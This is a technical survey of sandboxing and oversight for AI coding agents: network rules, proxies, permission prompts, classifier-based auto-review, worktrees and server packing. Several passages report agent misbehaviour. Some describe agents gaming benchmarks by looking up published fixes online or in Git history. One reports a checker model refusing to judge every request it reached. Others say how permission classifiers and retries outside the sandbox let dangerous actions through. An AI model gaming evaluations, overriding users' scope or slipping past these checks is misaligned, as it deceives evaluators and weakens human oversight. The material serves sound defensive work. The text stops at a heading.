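Many projects use Docker to start databases and other services for their tests, but Docker needs privileges that a process sandbox or ordinary container normally blocks. Claude Code's local sandbox can't run it. Anthropic suggests excluding Docker commands from the sandbox, which lets the tests run but leaves those commands unrestricted by the sandbox. Giving the sandbox access to the host's Docker service would be no safer, because that service can control the host.

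Another option is to run Docker inside a container with extra privileges, which weakens the outer container's protection. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a security comparison of five products, found that Daytona's privileged containers disable AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts what programs can access. The outer container's process limit also doesn't apply to the containers inside it.

Docker works better in virtual machines because it can use the guest's own kernel. Claude Code's cloud machines support Docker, and a setup script can download the images in advance. Anthropic then saves the disk for later sessions, but the agent has to restart the containers in each session.

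The training system in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives each sandbox read-only access to the host's copies of container images, which avoids downloading and unpacking the same images in every sandbox. The container software can start from these copies, so the sandbox doesn't need access to the image registry or a password for it.

### Rules that change during a task

Task setup often needs broader network access than the agent does, and grading may need different access again. In DeepSeek's system, the program that requests a sandbox also specifies its network rules. Huang and colleagues' sample request allows the Python registry and blocks npm. The server attaches a filter to the sandbox using eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel. The filter drops any traffic that doesn't match an allowed address, port and protocol. The platform can update the rules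 between stages of a task without restarting the sandbox.

In *Avalon-M1*, the command that replaces the setup rules finishes only when the new rules are in force, and the system waits for it before running the agent's first command. Otherwise, the agent might briefly have the access intended for setup. In Claude Code on the web, a change to the network settings reaches running sessions within about a minute. That is fast enough for a developer adding a domain but too slow for an automatic switch between stages.

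Cursor, the code editor company, restricts network access during evaluations because many coding benchmarks use old bugs from public projects, and an agent with open internet access can find the published fix. Jain explains in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Cursor's stricter test system blocks the network by default and uses a proxy to allow access only to package registries. The system also hides the project's Git history until scoring.

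| Model | SWE-bench Pro, standard system | SWE-bench Pro, stricter system |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Cursor made both changes at once, so the scores don't measure the effect of the network rules alone. But an AI auditor reviewed 731 Opus 4.8 Max runs and found that the agent had looked up the fix online in 57% of them and in the Git history in 9%, which suggests that the network rules account for most of the difference. Blocked downloads might also have caused some failures, but the score of an older model, Opus 4.6, fell by less than a point. It should have fallen further if the proxy had often blocked files that agents needed for legitimate work.

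### How much delay a proxy adds

A proxy on the same machine adds very little delay. *CapSeal* (2026) uses 500 trials per protocol to measure a program that holds credentials and makes requests for an agent.

| Request | Direct, median | Through CapSeal, median | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP | 0.160 ms | 0.309 ms | 0.149 ms |
| SSH command | 7.470 ms | 7.678 ms | 0.208 ms |

At that rate, 15 HTTP requests would add about 2 ms to a task. These tests ran no model and used local servers, so they exclude the time a request would take to reach a remote proxy. More elaborate designs add more time. With Abdollahi and colleagues' second virtual machine, local tool calls took 39% longer on network-heavy tasks.

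*Tracekit Box* reports times for complete tests, from a single run. A simple command took 0.06 seconds, a request in which the proxy inserted a secret took 0.10 seconds, and installing a small Python package took 2.25 seconds. These figures don't isolate the delay the proxy adds, because there are no times without the proxy for comparison and the package time includes the download. The developers have not measured how much traffic the proxy can handle, so an operator who expects thousands of sandboxes to install packages at once would have to test that.

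### How network failures appear

A blocked domain can look like a broken build. If an agent runs `npm install` and one package tries to download a file from a site that isn't on the allowlist, the log ends with a download error, and the agent may start changing package versions or build settings. In the forum thread *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, a user reported that packages installed correctly in OpenAI's published image but not in the cloud sandbox. Network rules could cause this, but so could other differences between the two environments, and the user had no interactive terminal to investigate the cause.

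Such problems are easier to diagnose when the sandbox reports clearly what it blocked or why. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* immediately returns an error with the reason, so the tool doesn't hang until it times out. When GitHub's firewall blocks Copilot, a warning in the pull request lists the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it.

Some programs ignore the proxy settings and try to connect directly. In *Codex internet access not working*, another forum thread, a user got a network-unreachable error in tests even though internet access was on. A reply explained that requests made with Node's `fetch` function must be configured to use the proxy. Someone else with the same error had already tried this without success, so the error can have other causes. Package installation had worked for that person, but it ran during setup, when different network rules applied.

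Other tools use the proxy but don't work properly with it. Bun, a JavaScript package manager, has known problems downloading packages in Claude Code's cloud sessions. Tracekit Box supports only web traffic, so a project that fetches code over SSH has to switch to HTTPS.

Allowlists also tend to grow. People add domains to unblock tasks and have little reason to remove them, since that might break another project. GitHub combines an organisation's list with each repository's, and repository administrators can't delete the organisation's entries. Anthropic's default list for cloud sessions includes all of `*.amazonaws.com` and `*.googleapis.com`, which cover services that many unrelated customers use. Anthropic warns in its guide to the local sandbox that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can let data leak.

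More specific rules can slow this growth. OpenAI lets users allow only the request types normally used for reading. In NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*, each rule for its OpenShell sandbox lists a destination and the programs that may connect to it, so a site approved for one tool is not open to the others. These rules need updating when a tool changes. *Avalon-M1* has a mode that records what a policy would block without blocking it, so an operator can test a shorter list on real tasks before enforcing it.

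### One-time and recurring work

| When the work arises | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Once for the organisation | Building or choosing the proxy, credential store, mirrors and logs |
| Continuously | Keeping them running, fixing security flaws, renewing certificates, updating shared lists |
| For each repository | Setup script, extra domains, credentials, branch rules, internal services and containers |
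| For each type of task | Network rules for setup, the agent's work and grading |
| For each task | Issuing credentials and switching rules, which software can do automatically |

In the cost formula, the first two rows count towards the organisation's fixed cost, O, and most of the third counts towards e, the cost of each environment. Hosted services cover much of the first two rows but leave most of the third to the user. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, informally asked users of coding agents what made sandboxes hard to use. The problems they reported included having to set up tools and logins from scratch.

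A repository's environment also needs maintenance after the first setup. Anthropic saves the result of a setup script for about seven days and then runs the script again, so an environment nobody has changed can break if a package has since disappeared from its registry. If the script takes more than about five minutes, Anthropic doesn't save the result, and every new session must run the script again.

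Suppose each repository takes three hours to configure and another hour every three months to keep working. A company with 100 repositories would spend 300 hours at the start and 400 hours a year after that. DeepSeek's containers use about 100,000 workspaces a week, so spending even one minute on network rules for each would take about 1,700 hours. People can't write a separate list for every task at that scale, so they need switches for whole services, such as DeepSeek's settings for PyPI and npm, even though these are less precise.

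## Permission prompts and several agents on one developer's computer

When an agent needs something its sandbox doesn't allow, someone has to decide whether to permit it. A developer running one agent may only need to click occasionally. With several agents, the developer's attention can limit how many are practical to run before the computer's memory does. The agents may also interfere with each other's work.

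### Allow, ask and deny rules

A permission rule pairs a pattern with a decision. In Claude Code, an allow rule such as `Bash(npm run *)` lets matching commands run without a prompt. An ask rule such as `Bash(git push *)` makes the agent wait for a person's approval, and a deny rule blocks the command. According to Anthropic's sandboxing guide, a pattern without an asterisk matches only that exact text, so `docker` matches the command with no arguments and `docker *` matches it with any arguments. Neither pattern matches a script that calls Docker internally, because Claude Code compares the pattern with the text of the command.

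If no rule determines how an action is handled, the session's permission mode does. Manual mode prompts the developer, while in auto mode a second model reviews the action. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan.

Turning on the sandbox, which is off by default, changes which commands cause a prompt. In the mode that runs sandboxed commands without a prompt, deny rules and specific ask rules still apply. A few harmless-looking commands can still cause a prompt, such as `FOO=bar npm test`, because a variable set in front of a command can change which program runs.

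A command that fails inside the sandbox may run again outside it, normally after a prompt or a model's review. An allow rule such as `Bash(curl *)` also approves this second attempt, so a rule meant to save a click can let a command run outside the sandbox without the developer noticing. Developers can turn off these retries or add an ask rule for them.

Some products ask for approval of larger steps. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding agent Devin asks for approval of a whole plan and later of the finished pull request.

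Developers who get too many prompts tend to write broad allow rules. A rule that allows every command beginning with `python` permits almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or start other programs. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI staff report that a sizable minority of the company's own users had such a rule. One user had permanently allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another copy of Codex with no restrictions. Claude Code's auto mode ignores allow rules this broad but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter.

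### What a prompt costs

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured how long people take to answer permission prompts. Thirty-four people without a software background took an average of 142 seconds to approve or deny 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant, or about 8 seconds per prompt. Another 44 people saw only the 10 actions that a model had not already approved, and took 120 seconds, or 12 per prompt. The second group saw 44% fewer prompts but took only 16% less time, probably because the remaining prompts needed more thought. Developers reading shell commands may be faster or slower.

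An agent often waits longer than the developer needs to answer a permission prompt, because the developer may be doing something else. In the coding sessions recorded for *TraceLab*, the agent spent 92.3% of the time waiting for the user's next message. Those gaps were not waits for permission, but an agent that needs approval while the user is away also has to wait for them to return. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories from Anthropic, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro describes an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. A permission prompt early in that run could have delayed the rest of the work until morning.

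Prompts also become less effective as people get used to them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most commands are safe, so these rates don't prove that people approve carelessly. However, the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which shows that they do object when they have something substantial to judge.

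An experiment gives more direct evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so developers might be more careful on real projects. The lack of risk is a weaker explanation for the decline during a session, although some testers may have been hurrying to finish.

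People in Yan's study who reviewed every action did much better, blocking 60% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task. They saw only 18 prompts, each describing the action in plain language, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. A prompt for a shell command usually shows only the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. One such prompt showed `python3 setup.py`, which can hide harmful code just as the earlier `pytest` command can.

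Developers' own accounts fit this pattern. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

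Developers who carefully review the code that agents write don't seem to be much more careful when approving agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

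People are reluctant to commit to standing rules that settle permission decisions in advance. A third group in Yan's study wrote one rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but the total time, including writing the rules, was not reliably shorter. This group also blocked fewer of the unwanted actions than the people who saw every prompt, mostly because its members approved those actions when asked.

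### The 84% figure

In *Beyond permission prompts*, Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. At the time, Claude Code without the sandbox required approval for most commands, except a few safe ones such as `echo`.

The post doesn't give the number of users or sessions or the period covered, describe the work, or define the comparison. Anthropic may have compared the same people before and after they turned on the sandbox, or people who chose the sandbox with people who didn't. It may have counted prompts per session, per hour or per command. Users who already had many allow rules would have had fewer prompts to eliminate. Anthropic calls the reduction safe but gives no count of harmful actions. Another version of the post, which Anthropic dates to 8 October 2025, omits the figure.

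An 84% reduction in prompts is plausible for a project whose commands mostly stay in one directory. The reduction would be smaller for a project that relies on Docker or regularly needs new domains, because Docker commands and new domains still need approval. The figure also doesn't apply to a new Claude Code session, since auto mode has already replaced most of the prompts.

In a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use of Codex, 9,280 of 10,000 actions ran inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would have needed a person's approval in manual mode. Many of the 9,280 actions, such as reading a file, might not have caused a prompt even without the sandbox, so these figures don't show that it removed 93% of the prompts.

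### Ten agents and one person

Suppose a developer runs 10 agents that each send 20 permission prompts an hour, and takes an average of 15 seconds to answer each prompt. Answering all 200 prompts takes 50 minutes, or 83% of the hour.

The agents also have to wait for one another. If prompts arrive at random times, answer times vary randomly and the developer does nothing else, a standard queue formula gives the average wait before the developer starts on a prompt:

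Wait = u / (1 − u) × s

Here u is the share of the developer's time that prompts take and s is the average time to answer one. With u at 0.83 and s at 15 seconds, the wait in the queue is 75 seconds. The agent then waits another 15 seconds while the developer answers. At 12 agents, prompts would take all of the developer's time and the queue would keep growing.

| Case | Prompts per hour | Share of the developer's hour | Average wait in the queue |
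|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds per prompt | 200 | 83% | 75 seconds |
| 8 seconds per prompt, as in Yan's study | 200 | 44% | 6 seconds |
| 84% fewer prompts, 15 seconds each | 32 | 13% | 2 seconds |
| 84% fewer prompts, 30 seconds each | 32 | 27% | 11 seconds |

With 84% fewer prompts, the wait falls by 97%. The wait falls further than the number of prompts because the developer is usually free when one arrives. The last row covers the case where a sandbox removes the easy prompts and leaves those that take longer to judge.

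The formula overstates the wait in one respect, because an agent that is waiting for an answer can't send another prompt. If each agent sends 20 prompts per hour of work, a version of the formula for a fixed number of agents gives an average wait of about 20 seconds. Under the same assumptions, the developer is busy 70% of the time and each agent is stopped 16% of the time. With 84% fewer prompts, the wait is still about 2 seconds.

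In practice the waits may be much longer, since the developer also writes code, attends meetings and goes home. The 15 seconds exclude the time it takes the developer to remember what each agent was doing. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 58% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents.

Twenty prompts an hour is a plausible rate for a busy agent. The agent in the earlier examples, which runs 40 commands in eight minutes, would produce about 22 an hour if 7.2% of its commands left the sandbox, as in OpenAI's snapshot. OpenAI's figure comes from agents that were already sandboxed, so turning on a sandbox doesn't guarantee the lower rate in the table.

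### Automatic approval

A model can answer most of these prompts for the developer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how Codex keeps the same sandbox and rules but sends requests to cross the boundary to a separate reviewing agent. Of the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. At that rate, the 10 agents in the example would together stop to ask the developer about once an hour.

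Claude Code's auto mode lets file reads, searches and edits inside the project go ahead without review. It sends most shell commands, web requests and other actions to a classifier, a model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The classifier first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the verdict is to block, the classifier reviews the action again, this time with step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier because they could persuade it to approve an action, and withholds tool results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, the classifier can't check whether a job the agent is trying to cancel belongs to the user.

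| Test set | Error | First verdict only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went too far | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the unnecessary blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be about 9 to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the branch's history.

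A wrongly blocked action usually leads to one retry, because the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it ends the session.

The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, who had caught 13.6%. Its accuracy didn't decline as sessions got longer. These results support using a classifier instead of routine approval clicks, but Anthropic still advises people to review changes to important production systems themselves.

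Independent researchers found much higher error rates on a harder set of tasks. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on requests to cancel jobs, restart services and delete old files or branches. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, and only the user's own files count as permitted. The user doesn't mention ownership, so the agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approves.

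The researchers then resubmitted the same actions with a sentence added to each request, such as one that limits deletion to files in the development area that belong to a named user and project.

| Product | Forbidden actions approved, original request | With the limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With the limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
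| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Error rates with the original requests were high mostly because the agents lacked information. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, neither the request nor any earlier tool output contained the rule that the action broke, and a person with the same information might have approved them too. A developer can avoid many such errors by adding one sentence to the request. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

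The checkers were also inconsistent. In three runs on the same 24 forbidden actions, Claude Code's checker approved 13, 10 and 16. Switching to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't help either, because it refused to give a verdict on any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so dangerous approvals fell but unnecessary blocks rose sharply.

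Another approach is to judge a command by its effects instead of its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, which takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the proposed command and records which files it changes and which connections it attempts. A model reads a short report of these effects. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves and restores the snapshot otherwise. This lets Caper distinguish a `make clean` that removes temporary build files from one that deletes the source code.

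On tasks with an ordinary-looking tool that destroys a protected file, harm occurred in 7.8% of runs with Caper and in at least 35.3% of runs with each of six existing systems. When the tools were harmless, Caper blocked only 1% of the same commands. Caper can't undo anything that happens outside the container, so it blocks outgoing network access. It also works only where the agent already has a container that can be saved and restored.

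Automatic review adds some delay. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says auto mode may slightly affect token use, cost and the speed of tool calls, but gives no figures. In *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a reviewing model took 1.57 seconds per step, compared with 3.75 seconds for the agent. A simpler model took 0.15 seconds but did not output a reason for its verdict.

Reviewing all 40 commands in an eight-minute task at 1.57 seconds each would add about a minute. Reviewing only the three or so that leave the sandbox would add about 5 seconds. Sending those three to the busy developer in the first row of the queue table instead would delay the agent by four and a half minutes. The extra model calls also cost money, although Anthropic stopped charging users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for them in August 2026.

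### How agents on one computer collide

With fewer prompts, a developer can run more agents at once. The Nuro engineer usually has three or four sessions open. If the agents all work in the same directory, one may overwrite a file that another is editing, or change a function while another's tests are running. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that an agent doesn't detect when another has changed the files it is working on, so it may look for the cause of a failed test in its own code.

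The usual solution is a Git worktree, a second working directory for the same repository, normally with its own branch. Each agent edits its own copy, and Git can detect conflicts when someone merges the branches. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) compared worktrees with a single shared directory in which a managing agent told the others which files to avoid.

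| Benchmark | One agent | Several agents, shared directory | Several agents, worktrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0-Lite (writing Python libraries) | 53.1% | 56.1% | 59.1% |
| PaperBench (reproducing research papers) | 57.2% | 55.5% | 63.3% |

On PaperBench, several agents sharing a directory did worse than a single agent. Those tasks don't come with a file structure, so the managing agent had no obvious way to divide the work.

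Worktrees take up less disk space than full clones because they share the repository's history. Suppose a repository has 2 GB of history, 0.5 GB of current files and 1.5 GB of installed packages. Ten clones from the server, each with its own packages, would take up 40 GB, while ten worktrees with their own packages would take up 22 GB. Packages account for 15 GB of the 22 GB. Git normally doesn't track them, so each agent also needs time to install them.

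A new worktree also lacks the developer's uncommitted changes. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes an assistant that copies those changes into the worktree, records them as a starting point and later transfers only the agent's edits back. If the project isn't in a Git repository, the assistant works directly in the developer's files.

Git can't detect every conflict when it merges branches. If one agent renames a function and another adds a call to the old name in a different file, the branches merge cleanly but the program fails. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) lists such conflicts among the problems that worktrees don't solve. People therefore try to give agents unrelated work. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), 11 of 14 participants divided their code and tasks so that agents wouldn't touch the same parts. One participant stayed on a single branch because using several became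 too confusing.

Worktrees also don't separate running programs. If two agents each start a web server on port 3000, the second server fails to start, and the second agent's tests may connect to the first agent's server and check the wrong code. If both test suites reset the same database, one can delete the tables while the other is reading them. A developer can give each worktree its own port range, test database and settings file, but has to set these up for every project.

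Caches are harder to divide because package managers often keep downloads in a directory that all of a user's projects share. Sharing saves time and disk space, but an agent that clears or damages the directory can break installations for all the other agents.

### Worktrees, sandboxes, containers and microVMs compared

| Arrangement | Collisions it removes | What agents can still share | What it adds |
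|---|---|---|---|
| Separate worktrees | Edits to the same working files | Git history, ports, databases, caches, memory | Files and packages for each agent, merging |
| Process sandboxes | Writes outside the permitted directories | Permitted directories, memory, disk space and, on macOS, ports | File and network rules, a small delay per command |
| Containers | Clashes over ports, processes and databases inside each container | Mounted directories and caches, one kernel, total memory | An image, writable storage and, on macOS and Windows, a Linux virtual machine |
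| Local microVMs | The same as containers, plus crashes of a shared kernel | Mounted directories, total memory and disk space | A kernel and reserved memory for each agent, copying or sharing of files |

A worktree doesn't stop an agent from writing elsewhere on the computer, and a process sandbox doesn't give two agents separate copies of the same directory, so the two work well together. Even so, they don't separate the agents completely. Committing from a worktree writes to the repository's shared Git data, so the sandbox has to allow that, and a mistaken Git command could then affect another agent's branch. By default, Claude Code's sandbox also lets all of a user's sandboxed commands write to the same temporary directory.

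Process sandboxes of this kind don't normally limit memory, so a heavy test run by one agent can slow down the whole computer. Each container can have its own memory limit and run its own database on the usual port. But if the developer has the containers share something, such as a package cache, they are no longer fully separate. Two containers also can't expose their servers to the developer's browser on the same host port.

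Linux containers need a Linux kernel, which macOS and Windows don't have. Container software on those systems typically starts one Linux virtual machine and runs all the containers inside it. If a laptop with 32 GB of memory gives 16 GB to the virtual machine, ten containers that all need memory at once would have less than 1.6 GB each, even with the rest of the laptop's memory free. Programs in a container also read files from the laptop's disk through an extra layer, which can slow builds that open thousands of small files. Keeping the project inside the virtual machine avoids that delay, but the developer's editor then has to connect to the virtual machine.

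A process sandbox doesn't need a virtual machine on macOS, because Seatbelt is part of the operating system. But on Windows, Claude Code's sandbox works only in WSL2, Microsoft's Linux virtual machine.

A local microVM for each agent is useful when agents need to run Docker themselves. In its comparison of sandbox environments, Anthropic mentions Docker Sandboxes, a free product that gives each microVM its own Docker service. The drawback is that each agent needs a separate kernel, Docker service and set of container images. Anthropic rates the effort of setting up a virtual machine as high, compared with medium for a standard development container and minimal or low for the built-in sandbox.

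For three or four agents that edit code and run ordinary tests, worktrees with process sandboxes are usually enough. *Glite ARF* (2026), an account of a research framework, reports up to twelve agent sessions at once in separate worktrees on one Mac with 48 GB of memory. That is 4 GB per session, about the highest peak that Zheng and colleagues measured for Claude Code. If each of the twelve agents had raised 20 permission prompts an hour, and each prompt had taken 15 seconds to answer, one person would have spent all their time answering them.

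## Running many sandboxes on one server

Sandboxes use little processor time while the model generates output, so a host that reserves cores for every sandbox leaves most of those cores idle. Oversubscription, which means allocating more cores than the host has, puts the idle cores to use. It works well as long as the sandboxes are busy at different times.

Suppose each agent needs four cores for 10% of the time and almost none otherwise, and the host has 64 cores. If the operator reserves four cores per agent, the host holds 16 agents. Without reservations it can hold more, and it is overloaded only when at least 17 agents are busy at once. If agents are busy at random times, independently of one another, the binomial distribution gives the share of time for which N agents overload the host:

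P(overload) = sum, for k from 17 to N, of C(N, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(N − k)

Here k is the number of busy agents, and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents from N.

| Agents admitted | Average processor use | Time the host is overloaded | Share of tool time that falls in an overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (reservation) | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 80 | 50% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 120 | 75% | 9% | 14% |

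Going from 80 to 120 agents increases the work by 50% but makes overloads about 40 times as common. The last column is higher than the one before it because overloads happen when many commands are running, so they affect a larger share of commands than of time.

A mild processor overload only slows the agents down. If 20 agents are busy, each gets 3.2 cores instead of four, and a command that can use all four takes 25% longer. An operator can't apply the same calculation to memory, because idle agents keep theirs and running out does more damage.

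### Why bursts coincide

During training, sandboxes' demands on a server are not independent. A single job on DeepSeek's platform can request up to 32,000 sandboxes, and Huang and colleagues report that these requests arrive within a short window. The sandboxes therefore all prepare their environments at about the same time. Each then alternates between waiting and running commands, and ends with a test phase that can briefly raise demand again.

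Attempts at the same task are especially likely to be busy at the same time because they start from the same files and often begin with similar commands. Suppose the 80 agents in the example are ten groups of eight, and the agents in each group are always busy at the same time. Each busy group needs 32 cores, so the host is overloaded whenever three or more groups are busy at once. That happens 7% of the time, compared with 0.2% for independent agents, although average processor use is still 50%. Real attempts diverge as the model makes different choices, so the overload rate for a real batch should fall between the two figures.

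*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on one of DeepSeek's models, describes a training system that starts a new group of attempts at one task whenever enough earlier attempts have finished, regardless of which tasks they belonged to. This helps keep the number of running attempts steady, and it should also spread out the set-up work after the initial burst. An interruption can bring the bursts back, because all of a job's agents stop and resume together.

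Batches also need a lot of memory. *BunshinRL* (2026) gives the example of 256 attempts at 4 GB each, which need 1 TB. The similarity between attempts, which makes them compete for processors, also makes their memory easier to share. The paper's system keeps one physical copy of the memory that attempts have in common and allocates private memory only as their tool calls diverge.

Agents can make contention worse. People who share a machine usually notice when it slows down and can agree to take turns, but *ToolSched* (2026) points out that an agent in a container is normally unaware of the agents in other containers. If a command fails for lack of memory, the agent may keep retrying it, which adds to the load that caused the failure.

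### What DeepSeek fits on a server

Over one week in early 2026, about 90% of DeepSeek's containers and microVMs used at most 5% of the processor capacity they had requested, on average, leaving idle capacity that other sandboxes could share. In a one-day sample from one server, the number of live sandboxes peaked at 1,048 containers and 524 microVMs. Other production servers have run stably with at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs.

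These densities imply very light use. DeepSeek's servers have about 190 cores each. If 3,200 containers on one server each had the four-core limit in the company's sample request, their limits would total 12,800 cores. Using an average of 5% of those limits would still take 640 cores, more than three times what the server has. The containers on the fullest servers must therefore use well below 5% of their limits on average, or have smaller limits.

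Memory is also limited. The servers average about 1.6 TB, which is roughly 0.5 GB for each of 3,200 containers or 2 GB for each of 800 microVMs. The median lifetime is 17.4 minutes for containers and 15.5 minutes for microVMs, and one in a hundred lasts more than three hours, so memory that a sandbox no longer needs can stay occupied for a long time.

Both memory-saving methods described earlier can fit more sandboxes on a server. Sharing one cached copy of image data lowered peak memory by 40.2%. A host must have room for the peak, so the same server could hold about 1.7 times as many microVMs if memory were the only constraint and grew in proportion to their number. Returning unused file data to the host barely changed the peak, but it helps when sandboxes peak at different times, because one can use the memory another has freed.

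To return memory to the host, the guest's kernel samples which pages programs have recently used and drops file data untouched for a set time. It combines the freed pages into larger blocks, normally 2 MiB, and reports them to the host, which can then reuse them. Sharing memory and returning it together gave the lowest overall memory use. In production, DeepSeek shares the read-only base images and toolkits, and reclaims memory from the larger writable disks, where the bookkeeping for sharing would use too much of the guest's memory.

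DeepSeek can also free the memory used by all of a job's sandboxes at once. When other work interrupts a training job on the graphics processors, the training system signals the platform to pause that job's sandboxes. For a container, the server freezes its processes and moves their memory to disk. For a microVM, it saves a snapshot and ends the process that runs the machine. A paused sandbox resumes automatically when it receives its next request. Huang and colleagues do not measure how much memory this frees or how long resuming takes.

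#### Protecting urgent work

Some agents have strict time limits, such as one that must make each game move within a few seconds. DeepSeek puts these in a latency-sensitive class and treats the rest as best-effort. Linux runs best-effort programs only when no latency-sensitive program needs the processor.

Priority alone does little to protect latency-sensitive programs, because each physical core on these servers runs two hardware threads that share most of the core's circuits. A best-effort program on one thread can slow down a latency-sensitive program on the other. DeepSeek therefore also uses core scheduling, a Linux feature that keeps unrelated best-effort work off one thread while latency-sensitive work runs on the other.

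Huang and colleagues tested this with a chess program alongside best-effort work that took up half of the server's processor capacity.

| Protection | Increase in the chess program's time per step |
|---|---|
| None | 45.2% |
| Priority and core scheduling | 17.3% |

Priority without core scheduling improved the time by at most 3.4%. The remaining 17.3% comes mainly from the processor's clock speed, which falls when many cores are busy, and from the cache and memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between memory and the processor) that the cores share. Core scheduling does not divide any of these. The result covers only the protected class, which gets processor time that best-effort agents give up. The test does not show how much those agents slowed down.

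#### Dividing a server into smaller ones

Sandboxes on an overfull server can also slow down because they compete for the same kernel locks. DeepSeek reduces this by dividing each physical server into several virtual machines. Each virtual machine and its containers use only one group of cores and the memory closest to them. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, this let each server run more than 2,500 live containers, up from about 1,000, before tasks measurably slowed down. The figure of 3,200 uses a looser standard, which requires the server to run stably but allows tasks to slow down.

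### When contention changes a measurement

For most coding tasks, a slower test run delays the agent but doesn't change what it learns. The problem is more serious when the agent is trying to make a program faster. If a profiling run needs ten cores but gets six most of the time, the agent may conclude that its last edit slowed the program down and undo an improvement.

Li and colleagues measure what they call tool-call fidelity by running the same tool call once in a sandbox with guaranteed resources and once in a sandbox that shares them, then comparing the running times and results. A call can return the right answer and still have low fidelity if it takes much longer in the shared sandbox.

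The distortion is hard to correct afterwards because the delays vary from run to run, so there is no single factor to divide by. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) compares times from local sandboxes with times from a separate execution service. Programs that were equally fast on the service could appear fast, moderately slow or extremely slow in a local sandbox. The paper also reports a test that repeated 724 timing jobs while other work took up 50%, 100% or 200% of the machine's processor capacity. Local timing became unreliable under this load. Training on such times would partly reward programs for running when the machine was less busy.

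The simplest remedy is to limit how many tool calls run at once. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* tests a limit equal to the number of cores, so with two cores, two tool calls run and the rest wait. The limit made requests faster in a document-search benchmark that depends heavily on the processor. In tasks that gain little from extra cores, it would mostly add waiting.

*ARL-Tangram* (2026) describes a more flexible version, which chooses how many cores and which ones each action gets, then takes them back when the action ends. The container keeps its memory throughout because, according to the paper, modern clusters have plenty. This reduces competition for cores but doesn't help a host that runs out of memory before it runs out of cores.

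### How TideSand works

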